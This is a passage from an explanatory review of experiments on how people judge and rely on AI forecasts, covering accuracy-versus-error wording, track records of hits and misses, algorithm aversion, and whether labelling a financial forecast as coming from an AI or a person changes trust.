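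People may also have understood the figures but paid less attention to the difference between them. An accuracy of 25% is a quarter higher than one of 20%, whereas an error rate of 80% is only about 7% higher than one of 75%. If two AIs seem about equally bad, it makes sense to choose the one with the larger prize or the smaller loss.

Or people may lean towards the larger printed percentage, which belongs to the $6,000 option in the "correct" version and the $8,000 option in the "incorrect" version. This could explain the results for gains but not for losses, where the same habit would push people towards the larger loss.

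A new pair of gambles would help separate these explanations. Suppose one AI is correct 80% of the time and earns $6,000 when it is, while another is correct 75% of the time and earns $6,400. Both earn $4,800 on average. In the "incorrect" version the figures are 20% and 25%, so this time that wording makes the gap look wider. The table shows how choices should move under each explanation when "incorrect" replaces "correct".

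| Explanation | 20% or 25% correct, gains | 20% or 25% correct, losses | 80% or 75% correct, gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get-rich-quick and loss aversion | Larger gain | Smaller loss | Larger gain |
| Misreading "incorrect" as the chance of the payoff | Larger gain | Smaller loss | Larger gain |
| Ignoring percentages that look similar | Larger gain | Smaller loss | Smaller gain |
| Leaning towards the larger number | Larger gain | Larger loss | Larger gain |

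The table doesn't show whether the effect comes from misreading or from the explanation that Kamada and colleagues prefer. To find out, researchers could show a random half of participants the conversion, as in "incorrect 80% of the time, so correct 20% of the time", and ask everyone afterwards how many of the AI's next 100 forecasts they expect to be right. If the effect disappeared among people who saw the conversion, and the others often answered 80, misreading would be the likely cause.

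### Choosing a system to deploy

Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, tested wording at accuracy levels closer to those of tools people might use. Their 468 online participants, mostly in the United Kingdom, imagined choosing an AI system for an organisation. Depending on their group, the system would diagnose an eye disease, screen job applicants, predict loan repayment or select offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

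All participants chose among three systems. The most accurate was right 95% of the time but gave no insight into how it worked. Another was right 85% of the time and partly transparent, and the third was right 75% of the time and fully transparent. Half the participants saw these accuracy rates, and the other half saw the matching error rates of 5%, 15% and 25%.

The researchers expected error rates to make people worry about mistakes and so choose the more accurate systems. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 0.81 times as high with the accuracy wording as with the error wording, a difference in the expected direction but not statistically significant (p = .226). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.58 to 1.14, so the experiment doesn't rule out a fairly large effect in that direction.

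The wording did change what people thought of the system they had chosen. Those who had read accuracy rates rated its competence 0.17 points higher on a five-point scale, after allowing for which system they chose, and their trust in it 0.18 points higher. The differences were modest, and the wording explained only about 1% of the variation in trust. Hunsicker and colleagues left out 50 people who failed checks on which wording or setting they had seen, so the results may not apply to people who barely notice the figures.

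The two findings are compatible. If stating error rates makes all three systems sound a little worse, people will rate them lower but still prefer the same one. Their choice would change only if the wording affected how the systems compare with one another.

This experiment is also relevant to two of the explanations for Kamada and colleagues' results. At high accuracy levels, error rates make the differences look larger, since 15% is three times 5% while 95% is only slightly more than 85%. People who ignore differences between similar-looking percentages should choose the most accurate system more often when they read error rates. People who lean towards larger numbers should choose it less often, because it has the smallest error rate. The small, non-significant trend fits the first prediction but is too weak to decide between the two.

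### Deciding whether to follow a forecast

Most users have one tool and must decide whether to accept its forecast, rather than choose between tools. Kim and Song (2020), in *The effect of message framing and timing*, tested this kind of decision by having people solve a problem with suggestions from an AI. Some participants read that the AI had an 80% accuracy rate, some that it had a 20% error rate, and others nothing about its performance. According to Hunsicker and colleagues' summary, people changed their answers towards the AI's suggestion most often when they saw no figure, less often with the accuracy wording, and least often with the error wording.

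The group without a figure shows that describing the AI as "80% accurate" led to less acceptance than saying nothing. If the experiment had included only the two wordings, readers might have concluded that "80% accurate" encourages people to follow the AI. The figure may have reduced acceptance because participants had assumed that the AI was right more than 80% of the time, or because any figure reminds people that the AI makes mistakes.

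Septiari and Goedono found a similar difference with counts in a 2019 experiment, also summarised by Hunsicker and colleagues. People were more likely to accept a decision aid's recommendations when they read that it was correct in 8 out of 10 cases than when they read that it was incorrect in 2 out of 10. So replacing percentages with counts doesn't by itself remove the effect of wording.

Accepting the tool's forecasts more often helps people who are less accurate than the tool and can't spot its mistakes, but it can hurt people who are more accurate.

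Responding to the wording can be rational. *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims* describes one theory in which a speaker's choice of words conveys information. Someone who writes "20% incorrect" when they could have written "80% correct" may be giving a warning, so it is sensible for a reader to become more cautious. In an experiment, researchers assign the wording at random, so it contains no such hint, but participants usually don't know that. Another theory in the paper is that people read these figures as minimums. "80% correct" then means at least 80% correct, and "20% incorrect" means at least 20% incorrect, so the first sounds like a better tool. A third theory is that positive words bring pleasant associations to mind.

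Evidence from financial advice is thinner. In a master's thesis, *Trusting the Machine*, Sprenger (2025) randomly assigned 324 people to read a positive or a negative text about robo-advisors, services that give automated investment advice. Those who read the positive text were more likely to accept an AI's investment recommendation. However, the two texts gave different information about the technology, so the result shows that favourable information can persuade people. It doesn't show what happens when the same accuracy figure is worded differently.

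Other recent studies have also varied something besides the accuracy figure. *Humans' Use of AI Assistance* reports that rewording a decision task can reduce people's reluctance to delegate it to an AI. *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025) describes research in which presenting an AI as competent made users more forgiving of small mistakes but did not restore their trust after a major one.

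### Giving both figures, or counts out of 100

A designer can use both wordings, as in "Correct on 80 of the last 100 forecasts and incorrect on 20." People who misread one figure still see the other, and the less flattering figure isn't left out. No experiment described here tested whether giving both leads to better decisions about AI forecasts, so the best available evidence comes from research on health information.

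*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* recommends stating the negative figure and then restating it once as a positive, as in 2 people in 1,000 dying and 998 surviving. Participants in that research liked the positive wording, but they may have understood the numbers less well when they saw it. Giving both figures can also irritate readers. *Evidence-based patient choice* reports that when a booklet for prostate cancer patients gave both, some readers felt it was talking down to them. The writers kept both numbers but described the second outcome in different words instead of just subtracting from 100.

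The evidence on counts is mixed. In the covid research, percentages appeared to be the clearest format, and people's impressions of the risk varied least with them. The same risk seemed higher when written as "x out of 100". *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* reports a similar result in three of four written scenarios about medicines, where side effects seemed more likely when people read counts instead of percentages, and also when they read the negative wording. A tool that is "wrong on 20 of 100 forecasts" may therefore sound worse than one that is "wrong 20% of the time".

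Other trials found no such differences. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* tested summaries of medical research and found that 91 readers understood positive and negative wording about equally well, and that 245 readers understood counts about as well as percentages. Trials of this size could miss small differences, but they give designers no strong reason to prefer counts.

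Hunsicker and colleagues gave every participant both a percentage and a count out of 100, but for only the correct predictions or only the errors. The wording still affected people's ratings. This suggests that showing both correct predictions and errors matters more than adding another number format, although only a direct comparison could confirm it. Researchers could randomly show people the correct figure, the incorrect figure, or both in either order, then measure how often they accept the forecast and how much they earn.

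A picture can show the correct and incorrect shares together, for example in a grid of 100 dots with 80 in one colour and 20 in another. *Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* cites several studies, mostly about medical decisions, in which graphs or grids of this kind improved people's judgements.

Replacing the figure with a word is riskier. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, reports that chatbots use "likely" for a chance of about 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%. A user who read "this share is likely to rise" could therefore take the chance to be about 15 percentage points lower than the model's estimate.

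If one tool has an error rate of 15% and another has 5%, the difference is 10 percentage points, but the second tool's developer could also advertise "two thirds fewer errors". *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* reports that, in health research, relative figures like this make differences seem larger and reduce understanding.

The average error of a price forecast has no simple positive equivalent. If a tool misses the price by 5% on average, calling it "95% accurate" may lead readers to think that 95% of its forecasts are right. The developer could instead state the average error alongside that of a simple rule, such as forecasting no change, to help users see whether 5% is good.

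Kamada and colleagues caution about using wording to steer users. Hunsicker and colleagues similarly worry that a provider can make a system seem more trustworthy without improving it. They suggest that stating error rates might help prevent over-reliance, but warn that users who hear about a system's weaknesses sometimes correct it when it was right.

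## Showing the tool's record of hits and misses

A developer can show users the tool's past forecasts and let them count the hits and misses, which avoids the choice between the wordings "correct 80%" and "incorrect 20%". But a short record is weak evidence of how good a tool is.

### What eight outcomes are worth

Suppose a tool that forecasts whether share prices will rise or fall is right either 50% of the time, which would make it useless, or 60% of the time, which would make it valuable. A user who thinks these equally likely sees the tool get six of eight forecasts right. Each hit is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely from the better tool, and each miss is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as likely. The whole record is 1.2⁶ × 0.8² ≈ 1.9 times as likely from the better tool, so the user should think there is a 66% chance that this is the better tool.

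| Hits out of eight | Chance that this is the 60% tool | Chance that the next forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 52.7% |
| 4 | 46% | 54.6% |
| 6 | 66% | 56.6% |
| 8 | 81% | 58.1% |

A record of six hits instead of two raises the chance that the next forecast is right by only about four percentage points. A useless tool also gets at least six out of eight right about 14% of the time, so someone who tries seven useless tools should expect one to have a record that good. A test needs about 150 forecasts to have an 80% chance of passing a tool that is right 60% of the time and only a 5% chance of passing a useless one.

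The order of the hits and misses matters only if the tool may be getting better or worse.

How much a user should learn from a record also depends on what they believed beforehand. Someone who starts out thinking every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely should put the chance that the next forecast is right at 70% after six hits out of eight, and at 30% after two hits. Reacting strongly to a short record can therefore be sensible for a user who knows nothing about the tool, but a mistake for one who knows how hard share prices are to predict.

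### The same records from an AI, a person and dice

In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested how people react to records of this length. They recruited 900 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and excluded the fastest 5% and the slowest 5%, leaving 810 to analyse.

Herold and colleagues showed every participant the same 24 records in random order, each a row of eight outcomes marked "Success" or "Failure". They told 274 people that the outcomes came from an AI model's stock-market predictions and 261 that they came from another person's. The remaining 275 read that each outcome was a die roll that counted as a success if it beat an unknown threshold, which stayed the same within a record.

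After each record, participants chose whether to count on the next outcome being a success. The researchers picked one of the 24 choices at random and paid £0.75 if it was right, so people who didn't count on a success earned the money if the outcome was a failure. Participants never saw the predictions or a price chart, so they had no opinion of their own to defend, which makes it easier to isolate their reaction to the record.

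The researchers obtained real records by asking ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and people on Prolific to predict whether a stock would rise or fall, given only its direction on the previous five trading days, and by simulating the dice on a computer. They then chose patterns that formed pairs. One record was 11110101, where 1 is a success and 0 is a failure. Swapping every success and failure gives 00001010, which has two successes instead of six but changes between success and failure at the same points. Reversing the order gives 10101111, which still has six successes but ends with four in a row. Comparing a record with its swapped version shows how people react to the success rate, and comparing it with its reversed version shows how they react to timing.

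Half the records were good, with five or six successes, and half were poor, with two or three. The researchers scored each participant by taking the share of good records after which the person counted on a success and subtracting the same share for poor records. Someone who counted on a success after 9 of the 12 good records and 3 of the 12 poor ones would score 0.5. The average score was 0.560 for AI, 0.608 for humans and 0.296 for dice.

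The gap between dice and the other two sources is large and clear, but the 0.048 gap between AI and humans is not. A simple test using one score per person found no significant difference between AI and humans (p = 0.19), but a regression on all 19,440 separate choices did find one (p < 0.001). Herold and colleagues registered both analyses in advance.

The regression's estimates also imply a gap of about 0.05, but the two analyses give different margins of error. The regression allows for some people counting on success more often than others, but assumes that everyone with the same source reacts equally strongly to a better record. If people differ in how strongly they react, one person's 24 choices are not 24 independent pieces of evidence about the group's reaction, and the regression will overstate its precision, a problem the simple test avoids.

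People reacted to an AI's record about as strongly as to a person's, or perhaps slightly less. Herold and colleagues conclude that people treat AI as "quasi-human", with reactions between those to humans and those to dice. Their claim that people react differently to AI than to humans depends on the regression, which would be better if it let reactions to the record vary from person to person.

The dice result is odd for a different reason. Participants reacted about twice as strongly to the records of stock predictions based on five days of price movements as to the dice records, although an informed person has much less reason to react to the stock records. If every threshold from one to six is equally likely, a dice roll has about a 70% chance of success after six successes out of eight and a 30% chance after two. Even after five or three successes, the chances are 60% and 40%. Participants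 who understood this would count on success after every good record and never after a poor one, and would score 1.

In an exploratory analysis, participants who did better on questions about probability and reasoning reacted to the dice records much as people reacted to the AI and human records. This suggests that some of the other participants thought "dice are random" and overlooked the fixed threshold. We can't tell which score would have been right for the AI and human records, because participants didn't know how accurate such predictions usually are.

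### Streaks

People sometimes expect a run of successes to continue (the "hot hand" belief) and sometimes expect it to end (the gambler's fallacy). Participants clearly expected reversals when they saw dice. They counted on a success about 14 percentage points less often when the successes came late in the record than when they came early. This was a mistake, because when the threshold for success is fixed, the order of past rolls doesn't help predict the next one.

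With AI and human records, the average reaction to the timing of hits was close to zero, and the two sources didn't differ. The regression found a slight expectation of reversal for AI, but this estimate, too, may be less precise than it appears. Either way, participants did not take an AI's recent run of hits as a sign that it would keep succeeding. A developer who advertises a tool just after a winning streak may therefore gain little from the streak itself, although choosing a period with more hits would probably impress people.

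### Choosing a source after good or bad results

After the 24 choices, Herold and colleagues told participants how many they had got right. The same pattern had often appeared more than once in the original data, sometimes followed by a success and sometimes by a failure, so the researchers could choose which outcome to use. They gave a random half of participants outcomes that matched the answers people usually gave, and the other half outcomes that mostly contradicted those answers. Among people who had seen AI or human records, the first group got about 16 of 24 right and the second about 8.

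Participants then chose between an AI and a human as the source of one final record.

| Source of the first 24 records | Chose AI after bad results | Chose AI after good results | Kept the same source after bad results | Kept the same source after good results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 47% | 65% | 47% | 65% |
| Human | 88% | 75% | 12% | 25% |
| Dice | 84% | 79% | not offered | not offered |

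People were more willing to keep a source, AI or human, after seeing good results from it. The increase was 18 percentage points for AI and 13 for humans, but the difference was not significant. By a rough calculation, its 95% confidence interval runs from −10 to 20 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

The feedback was about the participants' own scores. Someone who got 8 out of 24 right might blame the AI, their own choices or bad luck, so this was an indirect test of how people respond to a tool's errors.

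In the dice group, whose members had seen neither source's record, 82% chose AI. The figure was also 82% among people who had seen human records, but only 57% among those who had seen AI records. Seeing a mixture of successes and failures seems to have made AI less attractive without making humans less attractive. Curiosity about a new source could explain the drop for AI, but it should also have pushed people who had seen human records towards AI, and there is no sign that it did. The dice group also read a fuller explanation of the stock predictions just before choosing, so the groups differed in more than the records they had seen.

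### Forty rounds with a forecasting computer

In Herold and colleagues' experiment, each record could come from a different AI model, so participants couldn't gain experience with one tool. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, let 143 students at a German university work with a single forecasting computer for 40 rounds. Each round called for a forecast of whether a share would rise or fall, which the students could make themselves or leave to the computer. They earned 50 cents for a correct forecast, whether it was their own or the computer's.

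The researchers invented the share. Its price depended on four published figures, combined by a formula the students knew, plus a random shock. The computer applied the formula and ignored the shock, which averaged zero, so it made the best possible forecast and was right 70% of the time. The instructions stated this figure, and the students had to answer test questions about them. The share rose in exactly half of the rounds, so guessing would be right about half the time. Students could also apply the formula themselves with a pocket calculator, but only five did so consistently.

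After each round, the students saw whether the price had risen or fallen, how much they had earned so far and how much they would have earned by always using the computer. They let the computer make 25% of their forecasts in the first five rounds, 42% in the next five and 51% in the last five. Between the first five rounds and the last five, 79 students increased their use of it, 17 reduced it and 47 didn't change. By the end, they had seen the computer make about a dozen errors, so repeated errors don't always drive people away from a tool.

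Over 40 rounds, someone who always used the computer could expect to earn €14, and someone who always guessed could expect €10. The students used the computer for 46% of forecasts overall. If they guessed on the rest, they could expect about €11.80, which is about €2.20, or 15%, less than if they had always used the computer.

Luck can explain some of the early reluctance. A student who guesses has about a 24% chance of doing at least as well as the computer over the first ten rounds, but only about a 4% chance over all 40. Luck therefore can't explain why students still rejected the computer on 49% of forecasts at the end. Some may have enjoyed making their own forecasts or seen patterns in the price chart. Filiz and colleagues write that just under half of the students still had no desire to use the computer at the end, but the 49% is a share of decisions, so it could come from students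 who never used the computer or from students who switched back and forth.

All the students received feedback, so the experiment can't prove that feedback caused the increase. They might have grown tired of forecasting, although tiredness should build up late in the session and most of the increase came in the first ten rounds. The experiment also had no human adviser, so students who rejected the computer were relying on their own forecasts. They might have resisted a human forecaster with the same 70% record just as much.

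Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, provide better evidence that feedback matters, though not from finance. Students answered questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with a chatbot and then answered again. For the first four discussions, the researchers instructed some chatbots to always argue for the right answer and others for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, the chatbots that had been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and those that had been wrong 21%. When participants didn't see the correct answers, the chatbots that had been right persuaded them 38% of the time, and those that had been wrong 48%. A separate experiment that varied the feedback led to the same conclusion.

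A financial tool's record of hits and misses is hard to show because feedback on its forecasts comes late or not at all. A user has to wait 30 days to check a 30-day share forecast and perhaps years to check a loan forecast. A lender who rejects an applicant on a tool's advice never learns whether that person would have repaid.

### What people learned in the 2015 experiments

The students studied by Filiz and colleagues used the computer more as they watched it make mistakes, whereas people in earlier experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues were less likely to choose a model after seeing its results. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the contrast.

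In their first study, the model forecast students' class rank on a 0-to-100 scale and missed by about 23 points on average, so nearly every forecast was visibly wrong. The computer that forecast only "rise" or "fall" was exactly right 70% of the time. The 2015 participants also chose only once, so they couldn't try the model for a few rounds and return to it later. Nobody told them how often the model was right or kept a running total of what it would have earned them.

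The 15 forecasts people saw are also a short record. The model's average error was only about 3.5 points smaller than the participants', and 29 of the 90 people who saw both sets of results did not see the model do better. This result was much rarer in the airline task, where the model had a larger advantage.

Seeing the model's errors made people's beliefs about it more accurate, because some of the confidence they lost had never been justified. In the first study, people who had seen no results thought the model would come within five points of the truth 47% of the time, when the true figure was about 18%. People who had seen only the model's results estimated 28%, which was still too high but much closer.

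Most participants who had seen the model's results made the mistake of betting on the human, even though people who had seen both sets of results still estimated that the model would come within five points more often than they would (37% against 32%). People also thought the model was more likely to make a perfect forecast, which counts against one explanation Dietvorst and colleagues considered, that people chose the human in the hope of a perfect forecast. Among participants in the larger airline study who rated the model's chance of a perfect forecast higher than their own, only 63% bet on it if they hadn't seen its results, and 55% if they had.

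Their last study is the best one for comparing reactions to a model's errors and a human's, because the alternative to the model was another participant. People who had seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at about 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 among those who hadn't. For the other participant, the figures were 2.9 and 3.1. Confidence fell about twice as much for the model, although by a rough calculation the difference is only just significant. Confidence in the model also started higher and ended at about the same level, so the larger fall may be ordinary learning and needn't mean that people hold machines to a stricter standard.

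People may also think a machine is more likely than a person to repeat an error. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If a particular model does learn less than people do, its past errors are a better guide to its future ones than a person's would be. *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports five paid experiments on financial and healthcare tasks, with 1,167 people, in which participants used an algorithm more when a label described it as learning. The label would mislead users if the tool did not improve.

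### Do people punish AI errors more in finance?

Outside finance, the evidence is mixed. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites the 2015 work and a 2017 experiment by Prahl and Van Swol as showing that people rely less on an algorithm's advice after it errs. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller asked people to forecast a river's water level ten times. Everyone got the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The advice was badly wrong in the first round and good in the other nine. The researchers found no difference between the two groups in how much people relied on the advice after the error.

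Between the first and second rounds, the shift rate changed by about the same amount for both sources. But only 87 people remained in the analysis, and the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.26 to 0.28 for the difference between the sources. The average shift rate across both groups was only 0.36, so the experiment could have missed a very large penalty for the algorithm. Participants also saw the adviser's average error over 34 past periods, which gave them good reason to treat one bad forecast as an exception.

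From the second round to the last, the shift rate rose by about 0.3 more for the algorithm than for the expert. The difference was significant at the 5% level only after the researchers adjusted for people's initial expectations. It suggests that people may return to an algorithm sooner than to an expert, but the study had so few participants that the result needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

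Jones and colleagues also compared chatbots with human advisers, and found that a good record helped the chatbots more than the humans. They compared advisers that had always been right with ones that had been right half the time, so this could mean that people reward a chatbot more than a human for being right, or that they punish it more for being wrong. Finding out which would require a group that had seen no record.

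In the most direct test in finance, *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2023), young adults chose whether to tie their pay to a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. They cared about returns and had no strong preference for who or what produced them. After seeing errors, they lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the human manager. They were slow to move to the algorithm because they struggled to separate skill from luck, as we would expect from the example with eight outcomes.

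Herold and colleagues' main result fits this, because a poor record put people off an AI's stock predictions no more than it put them off a person's. The main hint to the contrary is that a smaller share of people chose AI after seeing its records, but curiosity or the different instructions may have contributed to that drop. Filiz and colleagues' study can't settle the question because its students never had a human adviser to reject for making mistakes.

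On this evidence, people probably don't punish an AI's errors much more than a human's on financial tasks. One reason may be that they expect anyone who forecasts share prices to be wrong quite often, so a miss surprises them less. If so, the result may not hold for financial tasks where people expect a computer to be nearly perfect, such as calculating a loan repayment.

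## Saying whether the forecast comes from an AI or a person

People reacted to a forecaster's track record in much the same way whether the forecaster was an AI or a person. But users often see only a forecast and a label saying where it came from. To test whether the label matters, researchers show everyone the same forecast and randomly vary the label. The label's effect includes whatever people infer from it about the forecaster's skill, motives or responsibility for mistakes.

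In the earlier label experiments, Önkal and colleagues found that people favoured human over statistical advice, while Logg and colleagues found that people favoured algorithms. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so newer experiments may be a better guide to how people respond to AI.

### A Goldman Sachs forecast under three labels

In *Man vs. Machine*, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) ran four experiments with 3,600 Americans who had invested in shares or exchange-traded funds. In the main experiment, 1,800 people first forecast the return on the S&P 500 over the next 12 months. They then read a forecast of 5%, with a sentence about modest economic growth, and made a second forecast. The wording came from a real market outlook by the bank Goldman Sachs. Stradi and Verdickt randomly varied whether participants read that the forecast came from Goldman Sachs analysts, from Goldman Sachs analysts using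 advanced AI tools, or from "an advanced AI model".

The researchers estimated each group's learning rate, which is how far people moved towards the 5% forecast for each percentage point between it and their own first forecast. Like the shift rate, it is 0 if people ignore the 5% forecast and 1 if they adopt it. The table uses the published estimates, which cover the 1,668 people whose expectations were between −30% and 30%.

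| Stated source | Learning rate | Credibility (1 to 7) | Second forecast of someone who first expected 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs analysts | 0.52 | 4.39 | 9.4% |
| Goldman Sachs analysts using AI | 0.47 | 4.26 | 10.1% |
| AI model | 0.50 | 4.14 | 9.9% |

All three groups moved about halfway toward the forecast. Adding AI tools to the analysts' label lowered the learning rate by 0.056 (p = 0.037), but this result is fragile. The p-value rises to between 0.055 and 0.070 when the researchers adjust for people's characteristics, and 0.037 would not be significant after correcting for testing two AI labels. The learning rate for the AI model alone was 0.027 lower than for the analysts (95% confidence interval roughly −0.08 to 0.03), so the experiment found no clear difference between them.

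Investors moved slightly further towards the AI model's forecast than towards the one from analysts using AI, but they rated the AI model's forecast as less credible. Compared with the analysts' forecast, they rated the AI model's 0.26 points lower (p = 0.001) and the one from analysts using AI 0.14 points lower (p = 0.085). In the University of Auckland press release *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?*, Verdickt says that investors view AI-generated predictions with the most scepticism. That is true of the credibility ratings, but not of how far investors moved towards each forecast.

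Stradi and Verdickt argue that people responded less to AI because they found it less credible. If that were the whole explanation, people should have had the lowest learning rate when the forecast came from the AI model. People also rated credibility after making their second forecast, so some may have rated the 5% forecast as credible because they had just moved towards it.

The AI label made a clearer difference on a secondary measure, each person's expected return divided by their rating of the index's risk from 1 to 7. Among people who had started with high expectations, this ratio stayed higher when the forecast came from the AI model (p = 0.002). This is consistent with a small reluctance to follow AI, but the ratio also depends on how risky people thought the index was.

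The AI model's label left out Goldman Sachs as well as the analysts, so some of the credibility may have been lost because the bank's name was missing. A fourth group that read about an AI model built by Goldman Sachs would have helped separate the two effects. The comparison between analysts with and without AI doesn't have this problem, since both labels name the bank.

The payment also gave people little incentive to be accurate. After a year, the five people closest to the actual return would each win €50, an average of about 14 cents per participant. Such a contest can also reward people for giving unusual answers, because someone who expects most others to answer 5% has fewer rivals at 9%. All three groups faced the same contest, so it doesn't explain the differences between them, but the second forecasts may not show exactly what people believed.

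### ChatGPT and the names of statistical methods

In another experiment, 600 new participants saw "ChatGPT" in place of the unnamed AI. The learning rates were 0.55 for the analysts, 0.49 for analysts using ChatGPT and 0.45 for ChatGPT alone. Neither ChatGPT rate differed significantly from the analysts' rate, although participants again rated ChatGPT alone as less credible (by 0.36 points, p = 0.007).

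Stradi and Verdickt suggest that investors may distrust ChatGPT even more than a generic AI model. But the two labels come from separate experiments, so participants weren't randomly assigned to one or the other, and the gap between the two estimates could easily be due to chance. Roughly pooling both experiments gives a drop in the learning rate of 0.04 for AI alone and 0.06 for analysts using AI. Only the second drop has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero.

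Another 600 people learned the source of the forecast they were shown only after making both of their own. They then rated the AI model's forecast 0.29 points less credible than the analysts' (p = 0.023). A label can therefore lower people's opinion of a forecast they have already used. This experiment couldn't measure the label's effect on updating, because people had already updated when they saw it.

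The last experiment compared four descriptions of an AI. Some of its 600 participants read only that an AI model had made the forecast. Others also read that the model used ordinary least squares regression (a standard way of fitting a line to data), a deep neural network, or a method with "Best Linear Unbiased Estimator" properties. The learning rates were 0.38 when no method was named, 0.57 for ordinary least squares, 0.36 for the neural network and 0.37 for the "Best Linear Unbiased Estimator" description.

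Stradi and Verdickt conclude that complexity makes people less likely to update. The evidence is clearer that naming ordinary least squares increased updating (p = 0.001), while the complicated-sounding names made no detectable difference compared with naming no method. Under textbook assumptions, ordinary least squares is the best linear unbiased estimator, so those two descriptions can refer to the same calculation, but their learning rates differed by 0.19. People responded most to the name ordinary least squares, even though research that Stradi and Verdickt cite finds deep learning better at forecasting share returns.

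The learning rate for the "AI model" label with no method was 0.38 here, compared with 0.50 for almost the same label in the main experiment. This gap between samples is larger than any gap between human and AI labels within an experiment, which is a good reason not to compare learning rates across studies.

After the main task, the first 1,800 participants received new information. Some imagined that the forecaster had cut the 5% forecast to 3% after six months. They lowered their expectations, and the size of the drop did not differ significantly between labels. But each combination of label and new information had only about 60 people, so the experiment could have missed a difference more than half as large as the drop.

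### Which investors responded to AI

Stradi and Verdickt also report that women, Democrats and people who know more about AI responded more to AI forecasts. They measured AI knowledge by the number of correct answers to five questions about AI in everyday life. The learning rates below come from their separate analyses of the main experiment.

| Group | Analysts | Analysts using AI | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
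| Men | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Women | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 3 of 5 on AI knowledge | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 5 of 5 on AI knowledge | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Not Democrats | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Democrats | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Each person saw a randomly chosen label, so differences across a row show the label's effect on that group. Differences between rows could have other causes, because gender and party weren't randomly assigned. Women in the sample, for example, were older than the men and trusted Goldman Sachs more.

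Labeling the forecast as an AI model's lowered men's learning rate but slightly raised women's, and the difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.014). When the analysts used AI, women's learning rate fell more than men's, so women weren't more receptive to AI in general.

People who knew more about AI responded a little less to AI forecasts and much less to human analysts' forecasts, so the difference between the two labels disappeared. If teaching investors about AI has any effect, it might therefore make them respond less to forecasts from Goldman Sachs without making them respond more to forecasts from AI.

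The analysis compared Democrats with everyone else, including independents, although the university's press release contrasts them with Republicans. When the researchers put gender, politics and AI knowledge into one model, the differences for Democrats were no longer significant at the 5% level. Only one of the six comparisons in that model would remain significant after a correction for multiple tests, the one showing that AI knowledge narrowed the gap between analysts with and without AI.

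### What people will pay for a forecast

A label may also affect whether people want a forecast at all. Hanaki and colleagues had 311 students at Osaka University bid for share-price forecasts. Each student forecast ten charts alone and then bid for forecasts from one assigned source, which was a machine-learning algorithm, the average forecast of 198 certified financial analysts, or the average forecast of 233 students at the same university. The students were not told how accurate their source was or that others were bidding for different sources.

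Students had 10 points to spend per chart, and their bid was the most they would pay for the forecast. For each chart, the computer then drew a random price between 0.1 and 10. A student who bid 4 points would buy the forecast for 2.5 points if that was the price drawn, but would get no forecast and pay nothing if the price was 6. Because the bid doesn't affect the price, people do best by bidding what the forecast is worth to them. If they bid more, they might pay more than it is worth to them, and if they bid less, they might miss it at a price they would have been happy to pay.

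With or without a purchased forecast, students then made a final forecast, which earned 20 points minus one for each percentage point of error.

| | Algorithm | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first bid (0 to 10) | 4.97 | 4.21 | 3.02 |
| Share who bid nothing | 6% | 8% | 20% |
| Shift rate after buying | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Points gained in accuracy with the forecast | 0.07 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
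| Change in points after paying for the forecast | −3.08 | −2.17 | −1.43 |

The first bids isolate the effect of the label, because students placed them before seeing any forecasts from the source. The other rows could also reflect differences between the three sources' forecasts. Students bid significantly more for the algorithm and the experts than for other students. The difference between the algorithm and the experts was only marginally significant (p = 0.095).

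The algorithm attracted the highest bids although its forecasts were the worst, and buyers of all three kinds of forecast lost money on average. To avoid a loss, students should have bid nothing for the algorithm, about 1.9 points for the experts and about 1.1 for other students. *Valuing Algorithms Over Experts* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that the forecasts were on average no better than assuming the price wouldn't change.

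That version presented the results as a preference for algorithms. The 2026 revision adds an experiment with 201 students that weakens this reading. For each of 20 charts, the students made their own forecast before bidding for the source's, and they received full feedback at the end of the round whether or not they had bought it. Half read a detailed description of their source and half read only "algorithm" or "human expert". The descriptions didn't raise bids. Among students who read them, first bids averaged 3.03 points for the algorithm and 3.75 for the experts, the reverse of the earlier order. Overall, students bid similar amounts for the two sources.

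Once students had bought a forecast, they relied on it more if it came from the experts than if it came from the algorithm. With the detailed description, the shift rate was 0.77 for the experts and 0.59 for the algorithm. Without it, the rates were 0.71 and 0.62. Students bid less as they gained experience, but they still bid more than the forecasts were worth.

The evidence suggests that these students would pay about as much for an algorithm's share forecast as for an expert's, and less for other students' forecasts. It is therefore doubtful that people will pay more for an algorithm's forecast than for an expert's.

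### Why bids and beliefs can disagree

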